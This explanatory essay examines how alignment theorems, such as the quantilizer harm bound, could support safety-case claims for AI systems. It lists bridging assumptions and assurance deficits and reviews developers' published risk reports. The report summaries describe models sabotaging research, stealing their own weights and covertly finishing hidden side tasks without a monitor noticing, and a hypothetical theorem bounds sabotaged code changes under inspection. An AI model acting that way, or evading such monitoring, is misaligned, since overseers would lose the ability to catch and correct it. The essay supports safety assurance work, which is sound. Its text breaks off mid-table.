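# From alignment theorems to safety-case claims: writing out and counting the unproven steps

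## Safety cases, theorems and the gap between them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, cars, oil platforms, medical devices and weapons. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, after which investigators wanted operators to argue explicitly that their systems were safe.

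In the last few years, researchers have tried to apply safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks only that developers be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) keep close to the older engineering meaning of the term, a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

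Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Theorists who work on it prove theorems about idealised versions of such systems, whereas a safety case is about a real system that someone wants to deploy. To use a theorem in a safety case, someone has to fill in the steps between the idealised system and the real one.

### A safety case for an insulin pump

Hawkins works through a small example, a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. At the top stands one claim, a true-or-false statement about the system: the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Nearly every word of it needs pinning down. "The pump" is the one in a particular design document. "Routine use" is whatever the user's guide describes. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The makers keep a log of hazards, the log has three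 entries, and so the top claim splits into three smaller ones:

1. The risk of hypoglycaemia (blood sugar below the safe minimum) is as low as reasonably practicable.
2. The risk of hyperglycaemia (blood sugar above the safe maximum) is as low as reasonably practicable.
3. The risk of infection from using the pump is as low as reasonably practicable.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these three claims to the top one. Evidence supports the three claims, possibly after several more rounds of splitting. It includes test results, design reviews, training records and audits of how people actually use the pump. Some of it can't exist when the engineers write the case, because nobody can audit the use of a pump that hasn't shipped.

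Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), an argument connects each claim to the smaller claims or evidence beneath it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which is more common, uses "goals" for claims, "strategies" for ways of splitting them and "solutions" for evidence. It also has separate boxes for context, such as the hazard log.

Even if all three smaller claims are true, the pump may not be adequately safe. In Hawkins's example, the engineers learn from earlier pumps that the materials can cause allergic reactions, which nobody had put in the log. All three claims could hold while a patient reacts badly to the casing. The step up to the top claim was therefore inductive, meaning that its premises made the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

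The engineers can make this step deductive by adding a fourth claim, about allergic reactions, and a fifth, that the log now contains every credible hazard. Given the definition of "adequately safe", the top claim then follows by logic. But the doubt has only moved from the step to the fifth claim, which nobody can prove, and the engineers know no more about the pump than before. They can at most show that qualified people compiled the log by a rigorous process, and give users a way to report hazards that turn up later. Safety engineers call the remaining gap in knowledge an assurance deficit. Hawkins notes that most reasoning in real safety cases is inductive.

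A safety case can also be badly done. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. He concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. Hawkins attributes such failures partly to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find that it is.

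### What a theorem supplies

A theorem is a statement proved by deductive steps from stated assumptions. If the proof is correct, later discoveries about the world can't overturn it, though they may show that the assumptions don't hold in a particular case.

Mathematicians call a theorem conditional when one of its assumptions is an open mathematical question. Cryptography has many such theorems. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption scheme is as hard as factoring a certain large number. The scheme's security against ordinary computers therefore depends on factoring being hard for them, which nearly everyone believes but nobody has proved. A conjecture is weaker still, because it is a precise statement that someone has proposed, usually with reasons, but without a proof. A safety case that starts from a conditional theorem or a conjecture therefore contains an unproven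 step even before it is applied to a real system.

The quantilizer is a good specimen of what alignment theorists prove things about. It is an idealised agent with a baseline, which is a probability distribution over actions and might describe, say, how a careful person would behave. The agent ranks the possible actions by how useful they look. Then it picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the baseline, keeping the baseline's proportions. The theorem is a bound on harm:

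expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the baseline

The proof takes a few lines. Let *q* be 1%. Discarding the bottom 99% of the baseline and scaling up the rest multiplies the probability of any action by at most 100. Harm is never negative, so expected harm also grows by a factor of at most 100. If the baseline's expected harm is one in a million, on any scale, the quantilizer's is at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds however the actions are ranked and for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

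Other results have the same structure but use a different idealised object. In debate, the object is a game in which two AI systems argue before a judge, and the theorems describe which questions the judge can get right when both sides play optimally. Another result bounds the probability of harm using an idealised Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to many theories of the world and updates them perfectly on what it sees. A further example is a conjecture about circuits, the networks of simple logical operations that computer scientists use to model computation. Roughly, it states that if a circuit has a property that would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence, then the property has a short explanation that a computer can check.

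None of these statements refers to a deployed system. A deployed model is a definite mathematical object, since its weights (the numbers that training produced) are stored in a file. But a theorem about safety also needs a definition of harm, a description of the users and a description of everything the model can touch, and nobody has exact versions of those. Theorists get their proofs by using symbols in their place. The quantilizer bound has a symbol for the baseline and a symbol for harm, and neither refers to anything in particular.

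To apply the bound to a product, someone must assert that the product picks its actions the way a quantilizer does, and that its baseline is harmless enough for a hundredfold increase in harm to be tolerable. These are claims about the world, and both could be false even if the proof is correct.

### What developers' published reports rest on

A theorem could in principle be a premise in a safety case for a real model. Do any of the safety cases developers have published use one?

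In *Safety Cases*, an early overview of the options, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments for AI safety into four kinds: the system can't cause a catastrophe (inability), the restrictions around it prevent it from causing one (control), it could cause one but won't (trustworthiness), or AI advisors at least as credible as human experts vouch for it (deference). They define the top claim as a probability of catastrophe below some threshold, such as 0.1%, over a set period. They expected that strong arguments that keep working on very powerful systems would require research advances.

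Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first hoped to build its case on nearly independent arguments close to the first three kinds, but this didn't work. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman explains why. Without monitoring, current models can already do a fair amount of damage, so an argument from inability is dubious. He was fairly convinced that the models have no hidden malign intentions, but he couldn't rule out rare cases where an odd context makes a model depart from its normal behaviour. No frontier developer had all the infrastructure that a compelling control argument would need.

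The pilot report that Anthropic (2025) published that October is a patchwork by comparison. It covers sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic defended three general claims: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work; it can't reliably cover its tracks on such tasks; and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable from one interaction to the next. Bowman counts a few dozen smaller claims beneath these, which the team then applied to nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research.

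The evidence is experimental and practical. In the SHADE-Arena test, evaluators give a model an innocent main task and a malign side task, and check whether it can finish the side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4 did very poorly when it reasoned in writing first, because it kept mentioning the side task. Anthropic acknowledged that better prompting might have brought out more skill. Other evidence came from alignment audits, monitoring, and the model's similarity to earlier models that the company knew better. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" but not negligible, and gave no precise probability because its staff could not agree on one.

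By February 2026 the argument had changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes four claims about the newer Claude Opus 4.6. The first three concern prior expectations (from experience with earlier models and the incentives in training), the results of an alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. The model's weakness, previously the first claim, is now the last. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model opens with the same claims, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two successive versions of it. But in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a different part of the February report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI automating research.

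This kind of evidence can fall short of a claim. In April, three days after publishing a risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Extending the results to the full system requires another assumption.

Anthropic's August 2026 report looks the most mathematical of the series. The company wrote expected harm from misalignment as a sum over different kinds of misalignment, split the main terms into factors, and argued that most of the factors were low. This method is sensible and makes the argument easier to criticise in detail, but the arithmetic would be equally valid for a very dangerous model. The conclusion depends on the sizes of the factors, which Anthropic estimated from observation and judgement, relying a good deal on the claim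 that the models can't misbehave covertly. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

OpenAI has been more cautious about the label. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it treats safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by 卜, lists the technical parts OpenAI wants covered: alignment training, containment in sandboxes and live monitoring. A second member of staff must also look for holes in the argument and write a dissent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also covers sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring.

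The main claims of Anthropic's reports and the safeguards in OpenAI's guidelines include no alignment theorem. The closest example is a published sketch of a safety case built on debate, which concerns a hypothetical deployment. The real reports depend on more mundane premises. Bowman, for example, mentions a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the pathways to catastrophe.

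Theory is still useful here. Much of the reassurance in the 2025 report came from Opus 4's limited capabilities, and that kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. Anthropic expected that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its alignment assessments. The quantilizer bound doesn't weaken as the agent gets better at ranking its actions, so a premise like that would be valuable in a safety case for a very capable system. However, someone must add further assumptions before the bound applies to any real system.

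The next questions are how many unproven steps separate a given result from a claim that someone could use in a safety case, and whether that number means anything. The insulin pump example gives some reason to doubt that it does. One engineer could count "The log contains every credible hazard" as a single unproven claim, while another could split it into claims about electrical hazards, chemical hazards and user error, and count three without knowing anything more about the pump.

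## What a bridging assumption is and how to write out all of them

Nobody can count the unproven steps between a theorem and a safety-case claim without first writing them down, and it is easy to leave some out. Let T be a theorem and let C be the claim that someone wants to defend. The bridging assumptions are statements B₁ to Bₙ, none of them part of the theorem, such that T and the B's together imply C:

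(T and B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ) ⇒ C

The arrow means logical implication, so if everything on the left is true, C must be true. You can therefore check a list of bridging assumptions for gaps by looking for a situation where everything on the left is true and C is false. If you find one, the list is missing an assumption.

A list containing only the statement "if T is true, then C is true" meets this definition for any theorem and any claim, but it is useless. A better list breaks that statement into pieces small enough for somebody to check, for example by reading code or auditing logs. It also relies on the theorem, so that C becomes less convincing if T is removed.

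The statement "a careful administrator's next action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the company's data" could be a bridging assumption in a safety case for an AI system that looks after file servers. It isn't a lemma, because a lemma is a mathematical statement proved on the way to a theorem, and no proof could settle how administrators behave. It also isn't evidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) define in *Assurance 2.0* as a description of some observation or experiment. A year of server logs would be evidence for the assumption. A defeater is a specific reason why the assumption, or the support for it, might fail. "The administrators knew that their employer was logging them" would be a defeater, because people may take more care when they know they are being watched. A log entry in which an administrator wiped the wrong disk would be another.

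### Substitution steps and side-claims

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter form of the Claims-Arguments-Evidence method. It allows only five kinds of argument step. A step may make a vague claim precise, split a claim into one for each item on a list (such as hazards or components), calculate one quantity from others, connect a claim to evidence, or carry out a substitution, which is the kind of step used to apply a theorem.

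*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) explains how substitution works. The step starts from a property that one model has and concludes that a second model has some other property. A "model" here is any description of the system at some level of detail. Usually either the model or the property stays the same. The paper borrows an example in which a teenager wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and the teenager's father wants a safety case first. A parent can check that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Concluding from these facts that Tim is a safe driver requires a theory of how young men drive, which experts should develop and test outside the safety case. The safety case refers to the theory and adds side-claims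 that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim.

An alignment theorem can take the place of the theory about young drivers. For a quantilizer, the theorem bounds the expected harm per decision of an idealised agent. One substitution step would change the model from that agent to the actual software. A further step would change the property from expected harm per decision to the probability that the software causes a disaster within a year, and both steps need side-claims.

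A side-claim acts as a condition on the rest of its step: if the side-claim is true, then the other subclaims imply the claim above them. Logically, this is the same as

(side-claim and other subclaims) ⇒ claim above

so a side-claim is just one more premise, and in a chain that starts from a theorem the side-claims are bridging assumptions. Assurance 2.0 diagrams show them separately because they do a different job. The insulin pump's fifth claim, about the completeness of the hazard log, was a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby would also want it to say that the argument considers the hazards in combination as well as one by one.

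Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", because every inductive step contains an unnamed doubt, without which it would be deductive. They accept that an unfinished case will have such steps, and suggest adding a side-claim that reads "something missing here" as a stopgap. The side-claim makes the step deductive by stipulation, but no evidence supports it. It is logically the same catch-all as "if T is true, then C is true", but it is useful here because it stays in the diagram as an unsupported claim until somebody works out what was missing or decides that nothing was.

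An argument whose steps are all deductive is an informal counterpart of a proof. Its premises are reasonable or plausible rather than certain, and its conclusion can't be better supported than they are. Philosophers call this approach natural language deductivism. Govier coined the name as a criticism, because she thought the approach misrepresented ordinary informal argument. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the name "with pride" because they deal only with safety cases, where they think the standard should be higher.

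### Seven kinds of bridging assumption

Most of the assumptions in a chain from an alignment theorem fall under one of these headings.

1. The real system meets the theorem's hypotheses. For the quantilizer bound with *q* = 1%, this means that the product never makes an action more than 100 times as likely as its baseline does.
2. The formal terms mean what the claim means. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, gives a toy example. The Desert Bank is a bank, and banks are next to rivers, so a computer concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is fine, but "bank" has changed its meaning halfway. "Harm" could do the same if it stood for money in the theorem and for injuries in the claim.
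3. The constants are small enough. A hundredfold increase in harm is tolerable only if the baseline does very little harm.
4. Training reaches the state that the theorem describes. Theorems about debate assume that both sides play optimally, so training has to produce players that come close. For quantilizers the problem is more basic. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI called it an open problem how anyone would actually train a quantilizer.
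5. The property persists in use. Developers may test a system in spring and update it in summer, or users may start giving it a different sort of work.
6. The list of dangers is complete. The makers of the insulin pump needed this assumption about their hazard log.
7. The proof is correct. Rushby has had theorem provers find subtle flaws in his own formal verification proofs.

The headings overlap, but it matters little which one an assumption goes under as long as somebody writes it down. The list may well leave out some kinds of assumption. It works best as a prompt to look for missing assumptions once someone thinks they have finished.

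### How to write out a chain

It helps to work from both ends. People who start only from the theorem are likely to stop at whatever claim is easy to reach, while those who start only from the claim may never get to the theorem at all. A workable procedure is:

1. Write out the claim and pin down every word of it: which version of the system, in whose hands, for how long, and with how much acceptable risk.
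2. Write out the theorem with all its hypotheses, including any in the definitions. The quantilizer bound requires that harm is never negative, which is easy to miss.
3. Work down from the claim. Ask what would make it true, then what would make that true, until the answers look like something the theorem could supply.
4. Work up from the theorem. For each symbol, name the real thing it stands for. For each hypothesis, assert that the real thing satisfies it. For each constant, put in a number.
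5. Compare the two ends. If they don't match exactly, write the statement that would close the gap, or put "something missing here".
6. Go through the seven kinds and look for situations in which every premise holds and the claim is false. Add whatever would rule those situations out, and delete any assumption that the claim doesn't need.
7. Beside each assumption, note whether it has a proof, some evidence or nothing.

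People often skip the fifth item. Bloomfield and Rushby make it a condition of logical validity. If a step uses a claim C, the argument beneath it must establish exactly C, not a similar-looking C′.

### A quantilizer that looks after file servers

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results, including the bound on expected harm.

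To derive the bound in symbols, write p(a) for the probability that the baseline gives to action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) for the harm the action does, which is zero or more. No action's probability grows by a factor of more than 1/*q*, so

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/*q* for every action a.

Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ p(a)c(a) = (1/*q*) × expected harm of the baseline.

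The derivation uses only one fact about the quantilizer, the ceiling on Q(a), so the bound holds for any system that stays within that ceiling. A system that exceeded the ceiling for some action would break the bound if all the harm came from that action, so a system must stay within the ceiling for the bound to hold for every possible kind of harm.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to manage its file servers. The developers train a model to imitate the company's careful administrators. For each decision, the system draws 1,000 suggestions from this model, ranks them by how useful they look, and picks one at random from the best ten. The developers only need to train an imitator, not a quantilizer. The ceiling holds exactly, because each of the 1,000 draws is action a with probability p(a), and the system picks any given draw with probability at most 1/10. The probability that the system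 takes action a is therefore at most 1,000 × p(a) × 1/10, or 100 × p(a).

The company wants to claim that over a year of normal use, in which the system makes 10,000 decisions, its chance of destroying the company's data is at most 0.1%. Harm is 1 if a decision destroys the data and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected harm of a decision is the probability that it destroys the data. The chance of losing the data over the year is at most the sum of the chances at each decision, so a chance of at most one in ten million per decision would be enough.

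Working up from the theorem, suppose that an administrator's decision carries a risk of one in a million. Then the system's decision carries a risk of at most 100 in a million, or one in ten thousand. The two ends miss each other by a factor of a thousand. Over the year, the summed bound is

10,000 × 100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

and a probability can't be more than 1 anyway. The theorem is still true, but it tells the company nothing about the year.

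Changing *q* doesn't lower the bound enough to support the claim. With *q* = 1, the system only imitates the administrators, and the bound is 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit. With *q* = 1%, the bound reaches 0.1% after ten decisions, and staying within the limit for a year of 10,000 decisions would require a baseline risk of one in a billion per decision.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question, about quantilizers in general, of how anyone would know that the baseline was that safe. It uses the comparison of a large heap of apples with only one rotten, where a random pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apple. But somebody has to estimate how much of the heap is rotten. A common rule of thumb in statistics is that if *n* trials pass without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To support "one in a billion", the company would need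 three billion decisions without a disaster, which would take a hundred administrators, each making a hundred decisions a day, about 820 years. For "one in a million", they would need only 300 days.

The table shows the whole chain with the stricter number. In it, δ is the most that the imitation model's probability for any set of actions can differ from the administrators' probability for the same set.

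| Bridging assumption | Kind | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| The system never makes an action more than 100 times as likely as the imitation model does | Hypotheses | The proof above, plus a check that the code does what the description says |
| In every situation the system reaches, the imitation model matches the administrators to within δ | Training | Tests on decisions kept out of training |
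| In every such situation, an administrator's next action would carry a risk of at most r, and r + δ is at most one in a billion | Constants | Logs, but nowhere near enough of them |
| "Destroying the data" in the logs covers everything that the claim means by it | Meaning | Review by the people who own the data |
| For the whole year the software stays as tested, and it makes no more than 10,000 decisions | Persistence | Version control and a counter |
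| The system can destroy data only through the actions it picks | Dangers | Hazard analysis |
| The proof of the bound is correct | Proof | A few lines that anyone can check |

With these assumptions, each decision carries a risk of at most 100 × (r + δ), which is one in ten million, and the claim follows. The assumptions about training and constants are unproven steps by any reasonable standard of evidence, but the one about the proof clearly isn't. Someone else could split or merge the rows and get a different total.

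The δ is easy to overlook. If the imitation model's probability of taking destructive actions is just 0.001 higher than the administrators', the ceiling allows the system to take such actions up to one time in ten.

The phrase "in every situation the system reaches" also matters, because the system can bring about situations in which the baseline is no longer safe. Suppose the company has three backups, and each day an administrator deletes one with probability 1%, however many are left. The chance that all three are gone after three days is one in a million. But a system that scores actions by how much disk space they free may rank deletion top. Deletion then fills the whole of the top 1%, so an ideal quantilizer deletes a backup every day, and after three days none are left. The theorem held on each of those days, since 100 × 1% is 100%. Deleting a backup was harmless while others remained,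 but once the quantilizer had left the company with only one, the administrators' habit carried a 1% risk of losing it.

MIRI reports that Taylor showed ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when the ordinary actions in the baseline tend to be either very good or very bad. One remedy is to rank whole years of decisions instead of single ones, so that the theorem applies once. But with a baseline risk of one in a million per decision, the administrators' risk over the year may be as high as 1%, and 100 × 1% is again 1. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to a standard mathematical model of many-step decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for it. The extension generalises repeated games under a cost independence assumption, which anyone using it in a safety case would have to add to the list.

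The requirement that harm is never negative can also fail without anyone noticing. Someone might measure the administrators' net effect, with benefits offsetting harms. If 1% of their actions lose 1,000 units and another 1% gain 1,000, the baseline looks harmless on average, yet a quantilizer could pick only from the losing 1%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens to the guarantee when the part of performance that the agent's score leaves out can be positive. If that part has an upper limit, the guarantee survives but gets weaker, and at *q* = 1% each unit of the limit lowers the guaranteed performance by 99 units. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, quantilizers still have a guarantee, but either imitation or outright maximising has a better one. If it has no limit in either direction, quantilizers have no guarantee.

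Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: a car in a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The agent in each task received a flawed score. The hopping robot, for instance, got credit for leaning forward instead of for moving. Agents that maximised the flawed score did well on it but badly on the real task, and the quantilizers beat them every time. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with *q* = 1% did substantially better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the quantilizers' success didn't closely match where the theorem applied.

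Carey points out that the real agents met the theorem's hypotheses only approximately, since they learned from samples of human play rather than from the baseline itself. For pinball there were 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games. The experiments are decent evidence that quantilizing curbs this sort of gaming in small simulations, but poor evidence for the ceiling of exactly 100 times the baseline that the file-server chain depends on.

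### Is it worth writing the assumptions out?

Some alignment researchers expect any complete list of this kind to contain at least one implausible assumption. They compare the problem to building bridges before anyone knew about resonance, the build-up of large swings from small regular pushes. Resonance could bring down a real bridge, so an engineer who tried to prove a bridge safe would either have failed or have relied on assumptions that were false of real bridges. They think anyone trying to prove theorems about AI in a complicated world will likewise either fail or rely on false assumptions. They add that people extrapolate well without theorems all the time, for instance when they write ordinary code.

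Defenders of theory reply that resonance appears in the simplest models of vibration. A proof that a bridge is stable under all outside forces within a certain range of sizes and frequencies would have ruled out collapse from resonance, even if the proof's author had never heard of resonance. They concede that the assumptions in applied mathematics are often false. When the stakes justify the effort, engineers can calculate how wrong an assumption may be before the result fails, then check that the real error is smaller.

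The file-server example partly supports both sides. One hypothesis could be proved for a system that someone could build, and the allowable error in the others was easy to calculate. But the allowable error was one in a billion, and no realistic test could show that the real error was smaller, so for this claim, at least, the sceptics are right.

Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed making safety arguments, or similar ones, more formal, and found that none gave substantial evidence that the benefits outweighed the costs. He also doubted that formal methods would catch the errors people actually make. An earlier review of three real safety arguments had found 45 fallacies, including 16 cases of using the wrong reasons and 10 of misleading language. None of the seven types of fallacy it found was strictly an error of logical form. A proof checker can examine only logical form, so it would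 pass the argument about the Desert Bank. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may also not read symbolic logic. If formalising an argument causes them to make more mistakes than it removes, the system becomes less safe.

The best answers in Graydon's survey come from papers he was criticising. Rushby argued that machines could check the logic, leaving experts free for the parts that need judgement. He admitted that this is worthwhile only if bad logic is a significant hazard in real safety cases, and called for experiments to find out. Haley and colleagues, who worked on security requirements, found that writing the formal part first revealed which facts about the world security depended on. Some of their industrial partners saw no use in the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal one. Graydon notes that Haley and colleagues didn't explain why the first part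 had to be formal.

Perhaps it doesn't. Graydon distinguishes three meanings of "formal": fixed rules for laying out an argument, symbols in place of words, and deductive steps. A list of bridging assumptions needs only the deductive steps, which can be written in ordinary sentences, so a manager could read the table above.

Graydon's other complaint, that making the step over hazards deductive would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction", is harder to answer. This happened with the insulin pump, and it is also true of the file servers, since writing the assumptions down didn't make anyone's data safer. But the uncertain assumption about the baseline now includes a number, which the company can compare with its logs to see that 300 days of logs are too few by a factor of a thousand.

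## Assurance deficits and how to record them

In the file-server table, the column for possible support has entries like "Review by the people who own the data", which don't record what the review might miss or why the company decided that it didn't matter. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed a method for recording such things, which divides a safety case into two arguments. Graydon, one of the paper's four authors, also wrote the sceptical survey of formal arguments.

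### Two arguments and the points where they meet

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in some part of an argument. Almost all evidence has such gaps. Software testers, for example, may omit important cases, depart from the procedure or test the wrong version. People who write safety cases know this, so they add material to reassure the reader. Hawkins and colleagues complain that the only test for including something is often whether it has "any possible bearing on the safety of the system". The document then grows until its readers, and sometimes its writers, overlook the weak points.

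Under their proposal, the safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts that directly help show how the makers control a hazard, such as "The valve closes when the pressure rises." A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument, such as "The people who tested the valve followed the written procedure."

Assurance claim points connect the two. Engineers draw them as small black rectangles on the lines of a GSN diagram, and attach a piece of the confidence argument to each one. A claim point marks one of three kinds of assertion:

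- **Inference:** the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above them. For the insulin pump, this is the assertion that controlling the listed hazards makes the pump safe for routine use.
- **Context:** the background information, such as the list of hazards, is right for this argument and free of errors.
- **Solution:** the evidence is good enough for the claim it supports. Engineers who cite a stress test assert that it shows a component can stand the forces it will meet.

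Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, accepts claim points only for evidence. He thinks the reasons for an inference belong in the safety argument itself, beside the step they justify. He also follows Graydon in treating a context as a definition. A definition can't be right or wrong, so there is nothing to be confident about.

The insulin pump example still gives some reason to record doubts about definitions. Hawkins and colleagues split the pump's doses into "commanded" ones, which the patient requested, and "uncommanded" ones. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, so a hacker could trigger a dose, and a careless definition might not make clear which group that dose belongs to. The engineers could then analyse both groups and overlook the attack. Rushby would presumably record this as a doubt about the premise that the analysis of the two groups covers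 every dose. The disagreement makes little practical difference in a chain of bridging assumptions, where the steps are deductive and every doubt concerns a premise.

### What a confidence argument has to establish

At each claim point, the authors of the safety case have to persuade a sceptic of three things:

1. There are good reasons to believe the assertion.
2. The authors have identified the remaining assurance deficits.
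3. Those deficits are acceptable.

A deficit can guide the search for counter-evidence, but it isn't yet counter-evidence itself. Suppose a program must always return a value, and nobody has run the analysis that would reveal an infinite loop. The analysis might or might not find one, but knowing that nobody has run it gives the engineers a place to look in a search that otherwise has no boundaries.

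Hawkins and colleagues require anyone who calls a deficit acceptable to argue that counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the safety argument would hardly suffer if the assertion turned out to be false, or both.

Their version of the insulin pump's safety argument relies on a document that describes the pump's design. They consider whether the word processor might have corrupted it. Nobody has reported such a fault, so counter-evidence is unlikely. The engineers also test the pump as built, which would expose a defect in the document, so the argument isn't very sensitive to one. They also list the chance that somebody supplied the wrong version of the document, and the chance that patients alter their pumps, so that an accurate document no longer describes the pump in use. They point out that patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that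 the pump's own checks would very probably detect it.

The pump's checks are better reassurance than the lack of reports, because a patient who tampers with a pump has little reason to report it. The checks work without reports unless the tampering disables them.

Hawkins and colleagues give four ways to reduce a deficit:

1. Change the design, for example by adding a hardware backup when nobody can show that the software is reliable enough.
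2. Change how people operate the system, for example by limiting the conditions in which they use it.
3. Change the safety argument, for example by adding an independent source of evidence.
4. Produce more evidence for the confidence argument, such as software tests with wider coverage.

Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers could often "go on forever generating additional evidence", which makes deficits awkward to count. Their rule for stopping is that the effort should reflect the risk, which experts judge from how likely the assertion is to be false and how much that would damage the main argument. They leave it to others to put numbers on confidence.

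They also warn against looking at each claim point in isolation. Two lines of argument may share a deficit, in which case the second adds less than it seems to. A large safety case may have too many claim points to cover, so the work should begin with the parts that do most to reduce risk.

### A proof as a piece of evidence

Rushby recommends treating a computer-generated proof as a calculation, like a simulation of airflow over a wing. Safety-case writers need not reproduce the proof's steps, but they should explain why the proved formula means the same as the real-world claim, why the mathematical model matches the real system, and why the proof software, including the translations it performs, can be trusted.

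Hawkins and colleagues divide confidence in any piece of evidence into trustworthiness and appropriateness. For a proof, trustworthiness covers whether the proof is right, whether a proof checker such as Lean has verified it, and whether the checker verified the exact statement that the safety case cites. A successful check is about as good a reason to believe a proof as anyone could have, but somebody still has to compare the checked statement with the cited one, because the safety case may cite an earlier draft with different hypotheses.

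Appropriateness is about whether the theorem applies to the system in question. Strictly speaking, it never does, because the theorem is about an idealised object. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more useful test, which draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of "felicitous falsehoods", idealisations and simplifications that are false but helpful. Safety-case writers should search for these and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. An idealisation may be true enough for a spelling checker but not for a hospital.

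Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They found that searching for such falsehoods was one of the most valuable additions to current practice. This is only mild evidence, because they were testing their own method.

According to Hawkins and colleagues, arguing that evidence has integrity is generally easier than arguing that it is appropriate. With theorems the difference can be enormous, because a proof may be beyond reasonable doubt even though nobody has checked whether any of its hypotheses hold for the product. Safety-case writers who have to argue for integrity and appropriateness separately are less likely to treat the application of a theorem as being as certain as its proof.

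### An entry for an invented theorem

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent write changes to its pharmacy software. Before each change goes live, the hospital inspects it with probability 95%. An invented theorem describes an idealised version of this scheme. Assume that whenever the agent submits a sabotaged change, the hospital catches it with probability at least *c*, whatever has happened before. Assume also that the hospital blocks the first sabotaged change it catches and shuts the agent down for good. Then, however clever the agent is,

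expected number of sabotaged changes that go live ≤ (1 − *c*)/*c*

If the agent keeps trying, the average number of successes before the first failure is at most (1 − *c*)/*c*, and giving up early can only lower it. With perfect reviewers, *c* is 95%, so the bound is 1/19, or about 0.05. The hospital wants this average to be at most 0.1, which requires a *c* of about 91%, so the reviewers must recognise about 96% of the sabotaged changes they inspect.

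Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a template for recording a single doubt, or defeater, about a safety case. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for a good record, such as stating who found the problem, what should prompt another look, and what risk remains after the fix. They noticed that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". The hospital's entry combines some of their headings with the confidence pattern.

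| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over one year, the expected number of sabotaged changes that go live is at most 0.1 |
| Evidence | The inspection theorem, version 3, with a proof in Lean |
| Claim point | Solution: the proof is good enough for the claim |
| Reasons to trust the proof | Lean accepts it without gaps, and two mathematicians have read it |
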